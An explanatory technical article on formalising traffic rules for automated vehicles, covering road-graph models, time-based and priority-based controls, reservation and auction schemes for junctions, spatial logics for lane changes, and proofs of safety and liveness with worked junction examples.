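# Encoding traffic rules for automated vehicles: time-based and priority-based controls

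## Roads as graphs, and what it means for a plan to obey a rule

Encoding traffic rules for automated vehicles means rewriting rules written for human drivers as conditions that a computer can check against a planned movement. As *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) points out, the original rules are set out in ordinary language in statutes and driving manuals, and they differ between countries and sometimes between localities in one country. A human driver can use judgement at a give-way sign, but a planning program must be able to test whether any vehicle breaks the rule, given where each vehicle is at each time.

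United Nations Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, already requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. Companies have found this hard to do. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was investigating whether Waymo's driverless taxis still passed stopped school buses despite a 2025 software recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). That recall had covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). At the end of the month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, this time because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Encoding traffic rules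 well can prevent only some of these failures, because a car whose cameras miss a school bus will break even a perfectly written rule.

According to Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) in *No More Traffic Tickets*, developers typically leave traffic rules implicit and scattered over many parts of a vehicle's software. This often makes a rule hard to find, and the paper calls for stating the rules explicitly and in one place. A traditional shortcut in planning software is to treat a rule as an obstacle. A red light, for example, becomes a wall across the lane for as long as the light is red, and the planner looks for a way through the remaining space and time. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), this works for static rules but does not scale to rules about the behaviour of several road users. When a vehicle must give way, for instance, developers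 cannot place the wall in advance, because its position depends on what the other driver does.

Two kinds of rule can handle several vehicles at once. A time-based control lists the stretches of road that vehicles may use at each moment, as a traffic light does. A priority-based control fixes which of two conflicting manoeuvres gives way, regardless of the time, as a give-way sign does. Jianglin Qiao, Dongmo Zhang and Dave de Jonge formalised both in a 2019 conference paper, *Graph representation of road and traffic for autonomous driving*, which also introduced the road representation that both definitions use. The paper's university record shows only one citation, but the distinction is useful. Qiao's doctoral thesis, *Smart Traffic Control for the Era of Autonomous Driving* (2022), went further and sorted all traffic control mechanisms into these two kinds. The thesis supports this classification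 with examples but no proof, and it fits junctions better than traffic law in general, since a speed limit is neither kind.

### The road graph

Qiao models roads at three levels of detail. The coarsest is a map of regions and the roads between them, and the middle one shows intersections joined by lanes. Only the finest level records where each vehicle is at each moment, and it is the only level at which the thesis defines both time-based and priority-based controls.

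A road network can be modeled as a tuple (B, E, Bn, Bx). B is a finite, non-empty set of blocks, each a piece of road that holds at most one vehicle at a time. E is a set of arcs, where an arc is an ordered pair of blocks (b, b′) such that a vehicle may move from b to b′ in one step. Bn and Bx are the sets of blocks where vehicles enter and leave the network. A path is a sequence of distinct blocks, each joined to the next by an arc, and a complete path runs from an entry to an exit.

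The choice of arcs already encodes much of traffic law. In one of Qiao's examples, a two-way road of twenty blocks, an arc from b2 to b8 lets a car change lanes while moving forward, but a car cannot move straight sideways because there is no arc from b2 to b7. In another, a four-way intersection for left-hand traffic, a car turning right has to go through the blocks in the middle because no arc cuts the corner. The graph does not distinguish impossible moves from illegal ones. Thielscher and Zhang's *General Game Playing for Managing Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2025) rewrites the road graph as executable rules and separates the two. Its "edges" are all the moves a car could physically make, and its arcs are the subset that the road authority currently allows. The authority can then let a police car cut a corner by switching on an arc that normally does not exist.

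A small junction illustrates the model. It has five blocks: w in the west, s in the south, c in the centre, e in the east and n in the north. Its arcs are (w, c), (c, e), (s, c) and (c, n), its entries are w and s, and its exits are e and n. Car A's route runs from west to east along the path w, c, e, and car B's runs from south to north along s, c, n, so both cars must pass through c.

### From positions to traffic flows

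Before any car moves, the model needs each car's entry block, exit block, expected entry time and complete intended path. For car A, these are w, e, time 1 and the path w, c, e.

A traffic state is a snapshot. Formally it is a pair (V, τ), in which V is the set of vehicles now on the road and τ is a function that assigns each of them a block. Qiao requires τ to be injective, which means that two different vehicles never have the same block. A traffic flow is then a sequence of traffic states, one for each time step, under three conditions:

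1. A vehicle that is on the road at time t + 1 and was not there at time t stands in its own entry block.
2. A vehicle on the road at time t does exactly one of three things before t + 1. It stays where it is, it moves along an arc, or, if it stands in its own exit block, it leaves.
3. No two vehicles swap blocks between t and t + 1.

Here are three attempts at a flow for the small junction, with both cars waiting at its edge at time 1.

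| Time | A goes first | Both go at once | Nobody goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A in w, B in s | A in w, B in s | A in w, B in s |
| 2 | A in c, B in s | A in c, B in c | A in w, B in s |
| 3 | A in e, B in c | | A in w, B in s |
| 4 | A gone, B in n | | A in w, B in s |
| 5 | both gone | | and so on |

"A goes first" is a traffic flow because every move follows an arc, no block ever holds two cars, and each car leaves from its own exit. "Both go at once" fails at time 2, because τ would send both cars to c, so the row does not describe a traffic state. "Nobody goes" is also a traffic flow, because condition 2 allows a car to stay where it is indefinitely.

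Each car that crosses the junction spends one unbroken stretch of time in c, because no arc leads back to it. The two cars' stretches cannot overlap, so in every flow where both get through, either A has left c by the time B arrives or B has left c by the time A arrives. Flows with the same order can still differ in how long each car waits.

In "A goes first", B enters c in the same step in which A leaves it. A model can allow or forbid this. In multi-agent pathfinding, the problem of planning collision-free paths for many robots at once, Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019, *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*) call it a following conflict when one agent enters a place that another occupied one step before. A vertex conflict occurs when two agents are in one place together, a swapping conflict when two trade places, and a cycle conflict when a ring of agents all move round by one place. Qiao's model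 forbids vertex and swapping conflicts but permits following conflicts, and cycle conflicts among three or more cars.

Permitting following makes traffic efficient in theory. In one of Thielscher and Zhang's worked examples, a car enters a block in the same step in which the car ahead leaves it, then does the same one block further on. On a real road, this requires the two drivers, or the two computers, to start moving together, and if the leading car hesitates, the cars collide. Stern and colleagues describe two remedies. A planner can forbid following, or it can search for a k-robust plan, which stays free of conflicts even if vehicles run up to k steps late. At the small junction, a ban on following would keep c empty for one step after A has left, so B would cross one step later.

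Thielscher and Zhang forbid a car to enter an occupied block unless the car there moves away in the same step, and they forbid two cars to enter the same block together. These rules still allow two cars to swap blocks by driving through each other. This cannot happen if no two blocks have arcs in both directions. But Thielscher and Zhang also let the road authority send an emergency vehicle down a lane against the normal direction, which requires switching on the opposing arcs. The rules would then need Qiao's third condition as well.

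The model rests on assumptions that real traffic does not always meet:

- Time is discrete. It runs in whole steps, each standing for a short period, and every move takes exactly one step. A car therefore has no speed to lose and no braking distance. It can move at one step and stand still at the next. It also fills exactly one block, so a long lorry does not fit, although Stern and colleagues list extensions for large agents and for moves of different duration.
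- Vehicles are connected. The thesis as a whole assumes that every vehicle on the road drives itself and can communicate, so that positions and rules are common knowledge.
- Paths are known. Each vehicle declares its path before it enters. The definition of a flow does not hold it to the declaration, however, because Qiao treats the path as an opening proposal that vehicles may renegotiate on the way. Strictly, then, car A could turn at c and drive into n, where it would be stuck: no arc leads out of n, and A may leave only from e. In what follows both cars keep to their paths.

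How well blocks and steps approximate real cars is an open question. Qiao simulated junctions with up to twenty vehicles that accelerate and brake, but those simulations do not use the road graph.

### Compliance

A traffic rule can be identified with the set of flows it permits. This idea comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where processes running side by side compete for the same resources, much as cars compete for c. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of executions, where an execution is an infinite sequence of states. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. For traffic, let P(κ) be the set of flows that a control κ permits. A flow F complies with κ exactly when F ∈ P(κ). Qiao's definitions of compliance for time-based and priority-based controls both have this form and differ only in the test for membership.

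Compliance is therefore a property of whole flows, while a vehicle plans only its own part of one. Suppose car A plans to be in c at time 2. Under a time-based control, the schedule determines whether A may make that move. Under a priority-based control that obliges A to give way to B, we can't tell whether the plan complies without knowing what B will do. The same problem arises in the language that Thielscher and Zhang use, which computer scientists developed to describe the rules of games. In its standard form, a joint move is legal whenever each player's own move is legal. At the small junction, that would let both cars enter c together, because each may enter it alone. Thielscher and Zhang had to extend the language so that a rule can forbid a combination of moves that are individually legal.

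Qiao's model has no traffic state with two cars in one block, so a collision never counts as a breach of a control. This is convenient for describing traffic, but it means the model can't be used to prove that a control prevents crashes, because every flow is crash-free by definition, even under a control that shows green to everyone. A meaningful proof has to start from a wider set of sequences, in which τ may send two cars to the same block, and then show that this never happens when cars obey the control.

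### Safety and liveness

Both of Qiao's definitions of compliance restrict only moves. A car that stays where it is breaks no rule, so a flow in which no car moves complies with every time-based or priority-based control, even though no car crosses the junction.

Computer scientists handle this by separating two sorts of requirement, a distinction that goes back to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport. A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made both exact. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can bring it back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable moment and is beyond repair. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that lies in P. It is never too late for the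 good thing. (To treat a flow that ends as an infinite sequence, one repeats its last state for ever, which here is the empty road.)

"A and B are never in c together" is a safety property. "B eventually leaves the junction" is a liveness property, because no finite record of B waiting in s can refute it, since B may still leave later. In linear temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", these properties are written G ¬(A in c ∧ B in c) and F (B has left).

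Under the exact definition, a requirement that something good happen by a deadline is a safety property. "B leaves within ten steps" is an example, because by the eleventh step B has either met the requirement or permanently violated it. The word "safety" can also mislead. Mehdipour and colleagues stress that "stay in lane at all times" is a safety property in this technical sense, though changing lanes is often acceptable.

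Compliance as Qiao defines it is a safety property, because any breach occurs at a particular step and later good behaviour does not undo it. Whether a control lets everyone through is a liveness question and needs a separate proof. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed demand such as "both cars cross without colliding" can always be split into these two parts. One proves the safety part with an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. To prove the liveness part, one finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever, such as the number of cars still ahead of B.

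Deadlock and starvation can look the same to a waiting driver, but they violate different kinds of property. In a deadlock, several vehicles each wait for another in the group, so none can ever move. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property because a deadlock cannot be undone once it occurs. In starvation, one vehicle waits indefinitely while others keep moving. Freedom from starvation is a liveness property because the waiting vehicle could still get its turn at any moment.

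### Checking a plan, checking a control, making a plan

Compliance raises three different tasks, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

Checking a single flow, which Mehdipour and colleagues call monitoring, is the easy task. The program applies the test at each step of the flow. With n cars and T steps, a time-based control takes at most nT look-ups, and a priority-based control takes at most n(n − 1)T comparisons between cars. Monitoring can run on a recording or while the car drives. Developers of automated vehicles mostly run it live, because a breach found afterwards can't be corrected.

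Verifying a control means proving that every flow in P(κ) has some desired property, for any number of cars arriving at any times. Even the small junction has infinitely many flows, since either car may wait for any number of steps, so the flows cannot be checked one by one. A proof with a theorem prover can cover an unlimited number of vehicles, but it usually needs a person to guide it. Reachability analysis runs automatically, computing all the states that a system can reach and looking for unsafe ones. It was the most popular technique for automated vehicles when Mehdipour and colleagues wrote their survey. All the verification work they cover proves safety properties, and none of it proves that vehicles reach their destinations. The survey also considers traffic from the perspective of a single vehicle and leaves out traffic lights and the resolution of conflicts at intersections, so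 its methods carry over to controls for a whole junction but its results do not.

The remaining task is synthesis, or constructing a plan that complies from the outset. In Thielscher and Zhang's scheme, a car that arrives at a controlled junction receives the rules, the current positions and the plans that the roadside system has already accepted from other cars. The car gives this information and its own goal to a general-purpose solver. The goal might be to leave as early as possible and, among the plans that do so, to make the fewest moves. The car then proposes the resulting plan to the roadside system, which accepts or rejects it. Thielscher and Zhang report instant answers for a junction of twenty-two blocks with four cars, and leave systematic experiments with larger scenarios to future work.

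Suppose both cars at the small junction use this scheme and A sends its request first. The system accepts A's plan to be in c at time 2 and in e at time 3. B's solver has to work around that plan, and the earliest it can get B into c is time 3, which gives the flow "A goes first" in the table. Without a further rule, the cars cross in the order of their requests, so B would have gone first if it had sent its request just before A.

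## Controls that say which road may be used when

A schedule can determine which car crosses first without either car sending a request. Qiao defines a time-based control as a function α : T → 2^E, which assigns to each time t the set α(t) of arcs that are open (green) at that time. All other arcs are closed (red). A traffic flow complies with α if cars move only along open arcs. More exactly, for any time t and any vehicle v on the road at time t, if v is not in its exit block and is in a different block at t + 1, then the arc (τₜ(v), τₜ₊₁(v)) must belong to α(t).

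The definition exempts cars in their exit blocks because a car that leaves the network has no block at t + 1, so there is no arc to look up. The test applies only at the moment a car sets off, so a car that leaves w in the last green step complies even though the arc has closed by the time it reaches c. The test also does not apply when a car first appears in its entry block, so a schedule can hold cars at their first arc but cannot keep them off the network.

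### A traffic light as a schedule

Qiao's worked example is a four-way intersection for left-hand traffic with one lane in each direction. Of its twenty arcs, the twelve that lead up to the junction or away from it are always open. Four of the other eight lead from the approaches into the four blocks in the middle, and the remaining four join those blocks in a ring. A cycle of length λ has four phases, which may differ in length, and the remainder of t divided by λ determines the phase at time t.

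| Phase | Approaches open into the middle | Arcs open within the middle | Movements the thesis names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | west, east | eastward, westward | straight on or left, from west and east |
| 2 | west, south | eastward, southward | right from the west, left from the south |
| 3 | south, north | northward, southward | as phase 1, for south and north |
| 4 | east, north | westward, northward | as phase 2, for east and north |

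The schedule permits more than the movements in the last column. For example, the eastward arc stays open in phase 2, so cars from the west can still go straight on. Arcs also carry no information about where a car is heading, so a car from the west that wants to turn right may enter in phase 1, advance to the second middle block and wait there until the southward arc opens, blocking the cars behind it. Human drivers do this at many junctions. To prevent it, a designer would have to give turning cars their own lane or make the open arcs depend on the car's route, but Qiao's definition does not include routes.

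At the small junction with the blocks w, s, c, e and n, a traffic light could run on a cycle of six steps. The arcs out of c are always open. The arc (w, c) is open when t mod 6 is 0 or 1, and (s, c) is open when t mod 6 is 3 or 4. When t mod 6 is 2 or 5, no car may enter c. Cars A and B are again waiting in w and s at time 1.

| Time | Open into c | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from w | in w | in s |
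| 2 | closed | in c | in s |
| 3 | from s | in e | in s |
| 4 | from s | gone | in c |
| 5 | closed | | in n |
| 6 | from w | | gone |

B enters c at time 4. Without the light it could have followed A in at time 3, so the light delays it by one step. If both cars had arrived one step later, B would have gone first, because (s, c) opens at time 3 and (w, c) only at time 6. The order depends on when the cars arrive in the cycle, since this control has no rule that A precedes B. If A fails to move at time 1, its next chance comes at time 6, and it reaches c five steps late.

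### Open, reserved, predicted and occupied road

Suppose A enters c at time 2 and its motor fails there. At time 3 the light turns green for B. The schedule permits B to drive into c, since α(3) contains (s, c). Only the rule that a block holds at most one vehicle forbids the move. An automated car therefore can't take a green light to mean that the road ahead is clear, and its software has to distinguish four things.

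| | Meaning | Block c at time 4, with A stalled in it |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | Road that the schedule lets any vehicle use | Any car in s may enter it |
| Reserved road | Road to which one named vehicle has the exclusive right for a stated interval | B's, if somebody promised it to B for time 4 |
| Predicted occupancy | Road that software expects a vehicle to fill | Empty, if B's forecast assumed that A would drive on |
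| Actual occupancy | Road that a vehicle fills | A is in it |

The first two entries record decisions, which a breakdown does not change. A prediction can be wrong even if nobody has broken a rule. B has to avoid the space that is actually occupied, and it can learn which space that is only through its own sensors or from a message.

A reservation is also a time-based control, but which road is open depends on the car. Let R(b, t) be the vehicle, if any, that has reserved block b for time t. A flow complies with the reservations if R(b, t) = v whenever a vehicle v is in block b at time t. This condition is stricter than Qiao's because it applies to stationary cars as well as moving ones. If A has reserved c only for time 2 and stalls there past time 2, it violates the reservation even though it has not violated the traffic light.

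### Reserving space in a junction

The best-known scheme of this sort is due to Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, decides on requests that cars send before they arrive. Its standard policy is first come, first served, and works as follows:

1. The car sends a request with its expected time and speed of arrival, its size, its limits of acceleration and braking, and the direction in which it wants to leave.
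2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of n × n tiles and simulates the crossing in small time steps. At each step it notes which tiles the car would fill.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that time, the simulated crossing fails. The manager first tries a crossing in which the car accelerates as hard as it can up to its top speed, and then one at constant speed. It refuses constant-speed crossings below 10 metres per second, because a slow car would tie up the tiles for too long.
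4. If either crossing is free of conflicts, the manager reserves the tiles for the times in question and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration that the car must keep to. Otherwise it sends a refusal.

A car without a reservation may not enter. If its request is refused, it slows down and sends another, and if it detects that it will miss its slot, it cancels the reservation. A car relies on a slot only after receiving confirmation, so a lost message can delay it but can't cause a collision. The tiles also remove one of the road graph's simplifications, since a vehicle can fill many tiles at once and a long lorry can reserve more of them. The manager keeps each tile free for a margin of time before and after the reserved slot, in case the car is early or late.

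The same messages can reproduce older controls. To imitate a traffic light, the manager confirms every request but gives the next green period for the car's lane as the permitted arrival time. To imitate a stop sign, it refuses every car that has not stopped. Dresner and Stone conclude that their mechanism subsumes both. The messages can express both controls, but a "reservation" from an imitated traffic light is not exclusive, because the car behind may receive the same green period.

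First come, first served has a flaw when cars queue in a lane. The car at the front may fail to get a slot and slow down, while a car behind it reserves the tiles the front car needs, on the assumption that it will soon speed up. The rear car is blocked by the front car, so it eventually cancels, and this can happen many times. Dresner and Stone would have preferred to grant a slot only if every car ahead already has one, but the manager has no data on where the cars are. Instead, it estimates a car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives, so a car due in three seconds at 10 metres per second counts as 30 metres away. Once the manager has refused a car, it rejects requests from further back in that lane until a nearer car gets a slot. This makes the problem much rarer, but Dresner and Stone do not claim to eliminate it.

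They tested the scheme in their own simulator. In the first experiments, the junction had one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres per second, and cars could neither turn nor accelerate inside it. They compared the scheme with traffic lights whose periods were 10, 30 and 50 seconds. At the highest traffic level, all three lights were over capacity, while reservations on a grid of 2 × 2 tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. When the whole junction was a single tile, heavy traffic came to a stop. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a slot had to cross the junction at that low speed, so it held the tile for longer and made the next car slow down even more. The paper calls this a deadlock, although the cars are not waiting for one another in a ring. Allowing cars to accelerate inside the junction solved the problem.

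A finer grid did not always reduce delays. With two lanes in each direction, a 5 × 5 grid gave longer delays than a 4 × 4 grid, because cars travelling in opposite directions needed the same middle row of tiles even though their paths would not have crossed.

The full version had three lanes in each direction and 24 × 24 tiles, and one car in ten turned. Each setting ran for at least half an hour of simulated time. The average delay rose to 0.35 seconds at the higher traffic levels and was never more than a second above that of a hypothetical junction where cars can pass through each other. The imitated stop sign added about three seconds in light traffic and more as traffic grew. Dresner and Stone say delay fell by two orders of magnitude. Their 2008 results assume that every car is automated and obeys the manager. The lights in the comparison ran on fixed periods, and their delays came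 from the simpler one-lane simulator, so the figures show how much time fixed lights waste rather than how much a city would save today.

Many later systems keep reservations but assign them differently. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes one by Vasirani and Ossowski, in which the manager auctions reservations so that drivers in a hurry can get preferential access. According to *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025), scheduling each vehicle individually can also affect which routes drivers choose, which may cause unintended congestion elsewhere. *LIDSA* (2026) lists further extensions, including central slot assignment with formal safety guarantees and direct negotiation between cars, but objects that methods in this family do not natively reason about intent, priority or context. The objection is too broad on priority, because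 the 2008 paper already includes a policy that gives reservations only to cars in an ambulance's lane while it is approaching.

### Dividing the road by auction

A manager that handles requests one at a time can give a tile to a car that hardly needs it, just because its request arrived first. *Rule-Compliant Multi-Agent Driving Corridor Generation using Reachable Sets and Combinatorial Negotiations* (Mascetta, Irani Liu and Althoff, 2024) presents a method that divides the road among all the controlled vehicles together. The method works on any kind of road, not only at junctions.

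Each vehicle first computes its reachable set for every time step, which contains the positions and speeds it can reach by then. This set excludes states in which the vehicle would hit an uncontrolled car, based on that car's predicted movement, and states it can't reach without breaking a traffic rule φ, written in temporal logic. The remaining positions form the vehicle's drivable area. When the drivable areas of two controlled vehicles overlap, the vehicles bid for the overlapping part. The method divides the road into square cells, 20 centimetres wide in the experiments, and groups them into packages for the bidding.

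Let bₙ(C, t) be the value that vehicle n places on package C at time t, and let xₙ(C, t) be 1 if n receives the package and 0 if it does not. At each time step, a central program looks for the assignment that maximises

Σ xₙ(C, t) · bₙ(C, t),

where the sum runs over all vehicles and packages. There are three constraints:

- No cell goes to more than one controlled vehicle.
- Each xₙ(C, t) is either 0 or 1, so nobody receives half a package.
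- A vehicle receives a package only if all its cells lie in that vehicle's own rule-compliant drivable area.

As printed, the first constraint caps the total value of the winning bids on a cell at 1. This looks like a mistake, since the stated aim is one vehicle per cell. Under the last constraint, even the highest bid cannot give a vehicle the right to break a traffic rule.

In general, the time needed to find the best assignment grows exponentially with the number of cells. Mascetta and colleagues avoid this by fixing in advance which packages vehicles may bid for. The packages form a tree in which the whole contested area splits into connected pieces, the pieces into lanes, and the lanes into shorter and narrower strips. Starting from the smallest strips, the program compares the highest bid for each package with the total of the best bids for its parts and keeps whichever is higher. The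 time then grows only with the square of the number of cells. However, a vehicle can't bid for a combination outside the tree, even one that would suit it best.

A vehicle bids more for cells that let it make progress, drive faster or stay close to its intended path. The bid also depends on what else the vehicle would lose without the cell. If it loses a cell at step 2, it may no longer be able to reach some cells at step 3, and some cells at step 1 may become dead ends. The program traces these losses forwards and backwards through the planning period, and in the experiments the term for them had ten times the weight of each of the others. A vehicle whose drivable area has shrunk below a threshold enters a "survival mode", in which only other vehicles in that mode can bid against it.

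In one test, a car stands at the entrance to a long dead end while another blocks the lane beside it. An auction that considers only the current step sends the first car into the dead end. With the extra term for looking ahead, the first car slows down, the second overtakes, and the first can change lanes behind it. The other five scenarios cover merging, priority to the right and a closed lane, some with uncontrolled cars on the road, and the cars obeyed the rules in all of them. But these are demonstrations with a handful of cars, some placed to provoke a conflict, and they give no failure rate. Mascetta and colleagues also note that the trajectory planner they use after the auction is not guaranteed to find a drivable path inside the space a car has won, and they refer to a separate fail-safe method for when it doesn't.

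### Claims and reservations without a manager

Cars on a motorway can't rely on a manager every few hundred metres to allocate space. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) models cars that take and give up space themselves. It describes this process in multi-lane spatial logic, a formal language for statements about which pieces of road lie next to each other.

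Every car has a reservation in its own lane, which covers the car and its braking distance. To change lanes, it first claims a space of the same length in the neighbouring lane. A claim is like switching on the indicator, and the car may withdraw it at any time. If the claim overlaps with no other car's claim or reservation, the car can turn it into a reservation. It then holds space in both lanes while it moves over, and afterwards gives up the space in the old lane.

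In the logic, re(c) means that car c has reserved a piece of road, cl(c) means that c has claimed it, and free means that it is empty. A "chop" operator joins statements about adjacent pieces, so that one can write "E's reservation, then free road, then A's reservation" without giving any distances. Angle brackets mean "somewhere in view". The check that a car, called ego, makes before changing lanes asks whether there is any other car c with

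⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩,

that is, whether ego's claim somewhere overlaps with what c has reserved or claimed. Safety is the statement that no two cars' reservations ever overlap: ¬∃c (c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩).

According to *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015), the original safety proof shows that this statement is an invariant. Making or withdrawing a claim does not change any reservation, and giving up a lane only shrinks one. A reservation grows into a new lane only when a car converts a claim, which it does only after the check. Cars must also keep their distance within a lane as time passes. The argument works for any number of cars because each car needs to consider only what is in its view.

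The simplest version assumes that each car can detect every other car's braking distance, which no sensor can measure directly. In a second version, each car detects only the physical size of the others. Before changing lanes, a car therefore sends a request to a helper car in the target lane, which has data on its own braking distance and can reject the request. In *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, Linker (2017) rebuilt the theory in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. He too first proved safety under generous assumptions about the sensors, then showed how the controllers must change when the sensors are weaker.

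None of this guarantees that a car ever gets to change lanes. If two cars claim the same gap from opposite sides at the same time, each detects the other's claim and both withdraw. In the simplest version, this can repeat indefinitely.

*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) uses a later form of the logic that covers junctions. In this form, a car claims all the crossing segments on its path at once. In one example, a car turning right needs three segments. If any other road user has claimed or reserved one of them, the car withdraws its claim and waits.

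Schwammberger and Alves use the word "reservation" differently from Dresner and Stone, which can mislead readers who know Dresner and Stone's work. In Schwammberger and Alves's spatial logic, a reservation is the space a car is actually occupying, and a claim is the space it plans to drive on. Dresner and Stone's reservation is a promise of space for a future interval. If a car stalls at their junction, it overruns its reservation, whereas in the spatial logic it keeps its reservation until it gives up the space.

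Reasoning in these logics is hard to automate. The 2015 paper adds lengths and changes over time to the language and proves that even the purely spatial part of the extended language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine the truth of every formula. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, return to a finite grid of cells and a finite number of time steps, so a computer can search all the possibilities. A formula in their logic can switch to the cell of a named car and store that cell to check again later. The requirement that cars A and B never share a cell is written □¬@_A B, which means that at all times, B is not in A's cell.

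Tulcan and colleagues tested three search algorithms on following, crossing, overtaking and driving in convoy. The two optimised algorithms were exponentially faster than the basic one. The researchers recommend them for work done in advance, such as generating test cases, rather than for decisions on the road.

### A car that plans around the schedule

Thielscher and Zhang combine a schedule that applies to everyone with a separate plan for each car. When a car arrives, it receives the schedule as a list of road changes, each assigned to a time step. In their example, the road authority closes the arc from b10 to b9 at step 1, closes another at step 2, and opens two others at steps 3 and 4. An arc stays as it was unless the authority changes it. The authority, like every car, makes exactly one move per step, so a traffic light that closes two arcs and opens two others takes four steps to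 change. Qiao's function α can instead replace the whole set of open arcs in one step.

The plans the system has already accepted are written in the same form, as facts such as "v1 goes to b6 at step 0". They act as reservations, because every later car has to plan around them. A later car also uses them as predictions, since it has no other information about where the earlier cars will be.

The newcomer's solver uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes down only what counts as a solution. The program for a car contains the facts it has received, the rules of movement and three further instructions:

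- Choose exactly one move for each participant at each step.
- Discard any combination that contains a forbidden move.
- Discard any combination in which this car never leaves through its exit.

Each remaining combination is an answer set, and the car can read its own timed path from it. At the small junction with the six-step light, B would receive the light's schedule and A's accepted plan, which is to enter c at step 1, move to e at step 2 and leave at step 3. At each step, B may stay in s or try to enter c, but every attempt before step 3 would use a closed arc. In the earliest remaining plan, B moves to c at step 3, moves to n at step 4 and leaves at step 5.

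The programmer has to set the last time step in advance. If the search for B ended at step 4, the solver would report no solution, just as it would if the road were blocked, even though B only needs to wait a little longer.

The car's preferences can also conflict with what is good for the junction. A car that minimises its time of arrival and then its number of moves doesn't care where it waits. In Thielscher and Zhang's example the solver left it standing in its entry block for two steps, where it could be in the way of cars arriving later. They added a third preference, for making each move as early as possible. The new plan has the same six moves and the same time of exit, but the car moves up first and waits nearer the light. (The plans printed in the paper do not fit its printed schedule, though this does not affect the point about preferences.)

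Thielscher and Zhang's scheme moves the search from the roadside, where Dresner and Stone put it, into the car. Dresner and Stone wanted short messages and some privacy for drivers, so a car in their scheme learns only whether its own request has succeeded and may have to guess several times. Thielscher and Zhang's car can find a plan that fits at the first attempt, but only because it receives the position and plan of every other car in the area.

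It also depends on the cars carrying out those plans. If A stalls in c, B's facts still include the statement that A goes to e at step 2, so the best plan B's solver can find leads into an occupied block. Thielscher and Zhang describe how the authority can take over and replan for everyone when an emergency vehicle arrives, but give no procedure for a car that falls behind its plan.

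## Proving that a time-based control is safe

A car that falls behind its plan can cause a collision even if nobody has run a red light. To rule out such failures, a proof about a time-based control has to establish four things:

- The schedule never opens two conflicting arcs at the same time.
- Each vehicle clears the shared road before the schedule opens it to conflicting traffic.
- Each vehicle is physically able to keep to the schedule, by stopping at a red light or reaching its reserved slot on time.
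- Every vehicle gets through in the end.

The schedule alone determines whether conflicting arcs open together. A fixed cycle repeats, so a program can compare every pair of arcs in every phase. Qiao's four-way light has twenty arcs, which make 190 pairs, and four phases, so 760 comparisons cover every case. The light passes because no phase opens two arcs into the same block.

The same light does not give cars time to clear the junction between phases. Suppose a car going straight on from the west enters the first middle block in the last step of phase 2. The eastward arc closes as phase 3 begins, so the car is stuck in the path of northbound traffic until the next phase 1. This is a legal flow in Qiao's model because the northbound cars wait behind the stuck car. A real junction would need a few steps between phases in which cars may leave the middle but not enter it.

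Clearance depends on how cars move, but the function α contains no speeds. At the small junction with the six-step light, the last car from w can enter c at time 2 and the first car from s at time 4. The two stay apart only if no car spends more than two steps in c, and a proof has to assume this or derive it from a model of motion. The light does not separate two cars from the same approach, which may enter c one step apart. Only the distance the second keeps from the first prevents a collision.

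Proving that every car gets through requires both the schedule and the assumption that cars move when they can. The six-step light lets two cars per cycle into c from each approach. If the front car always uses its green step, the number of cars ahead of B falls by two each cycle until B's turn comes. If more than two cars arrive on an approach per cycle, its queue grows without limit. Each car still gets through eventually, but later arrivals wait longer and longer.

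### Clearance times and timing error

Suppose a 5-metre car crosses a 20-metre junction at 10 metres per second. It must travel 25 metres for its rear to clear the far side, so it occupies the junction for 25/10 = 2.5 seconds. If the car instead starts from a standstill at the edge and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the same distance takes 5 seconds. A gap of 2.5 seconds between phases is therefore enough for traffic moving at 10 metres per second, but not for a car that sets off at the last moment of green.

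Two cars whose paths cross at a single point need a shorter gap. *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Khayatian, 2021) sets it at (l + b)/v, where l is the length of the longest vehicle, b is a buffer for sensor error and v is the slowest speed the intersection manager assigns. With l = 5 metres, b = 1 metre and v = 5 metres per second, the second car must reach the point 1.2 seconds after the first.

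Cars also arrive early or late. If each car needs a zone for 2 seconds and all arrive on time, the zone serves 3,600/2 = 1,800 vehicles an hour. If any car may be half a second early or late, the manager has to keep half a second free at each end of every slot. Each slot then lasts 3 seconds, and capacity falls by a third, to 1,200 vehicles an hour. With an error of a tenth of a second, the zone would still serve about 1,640.

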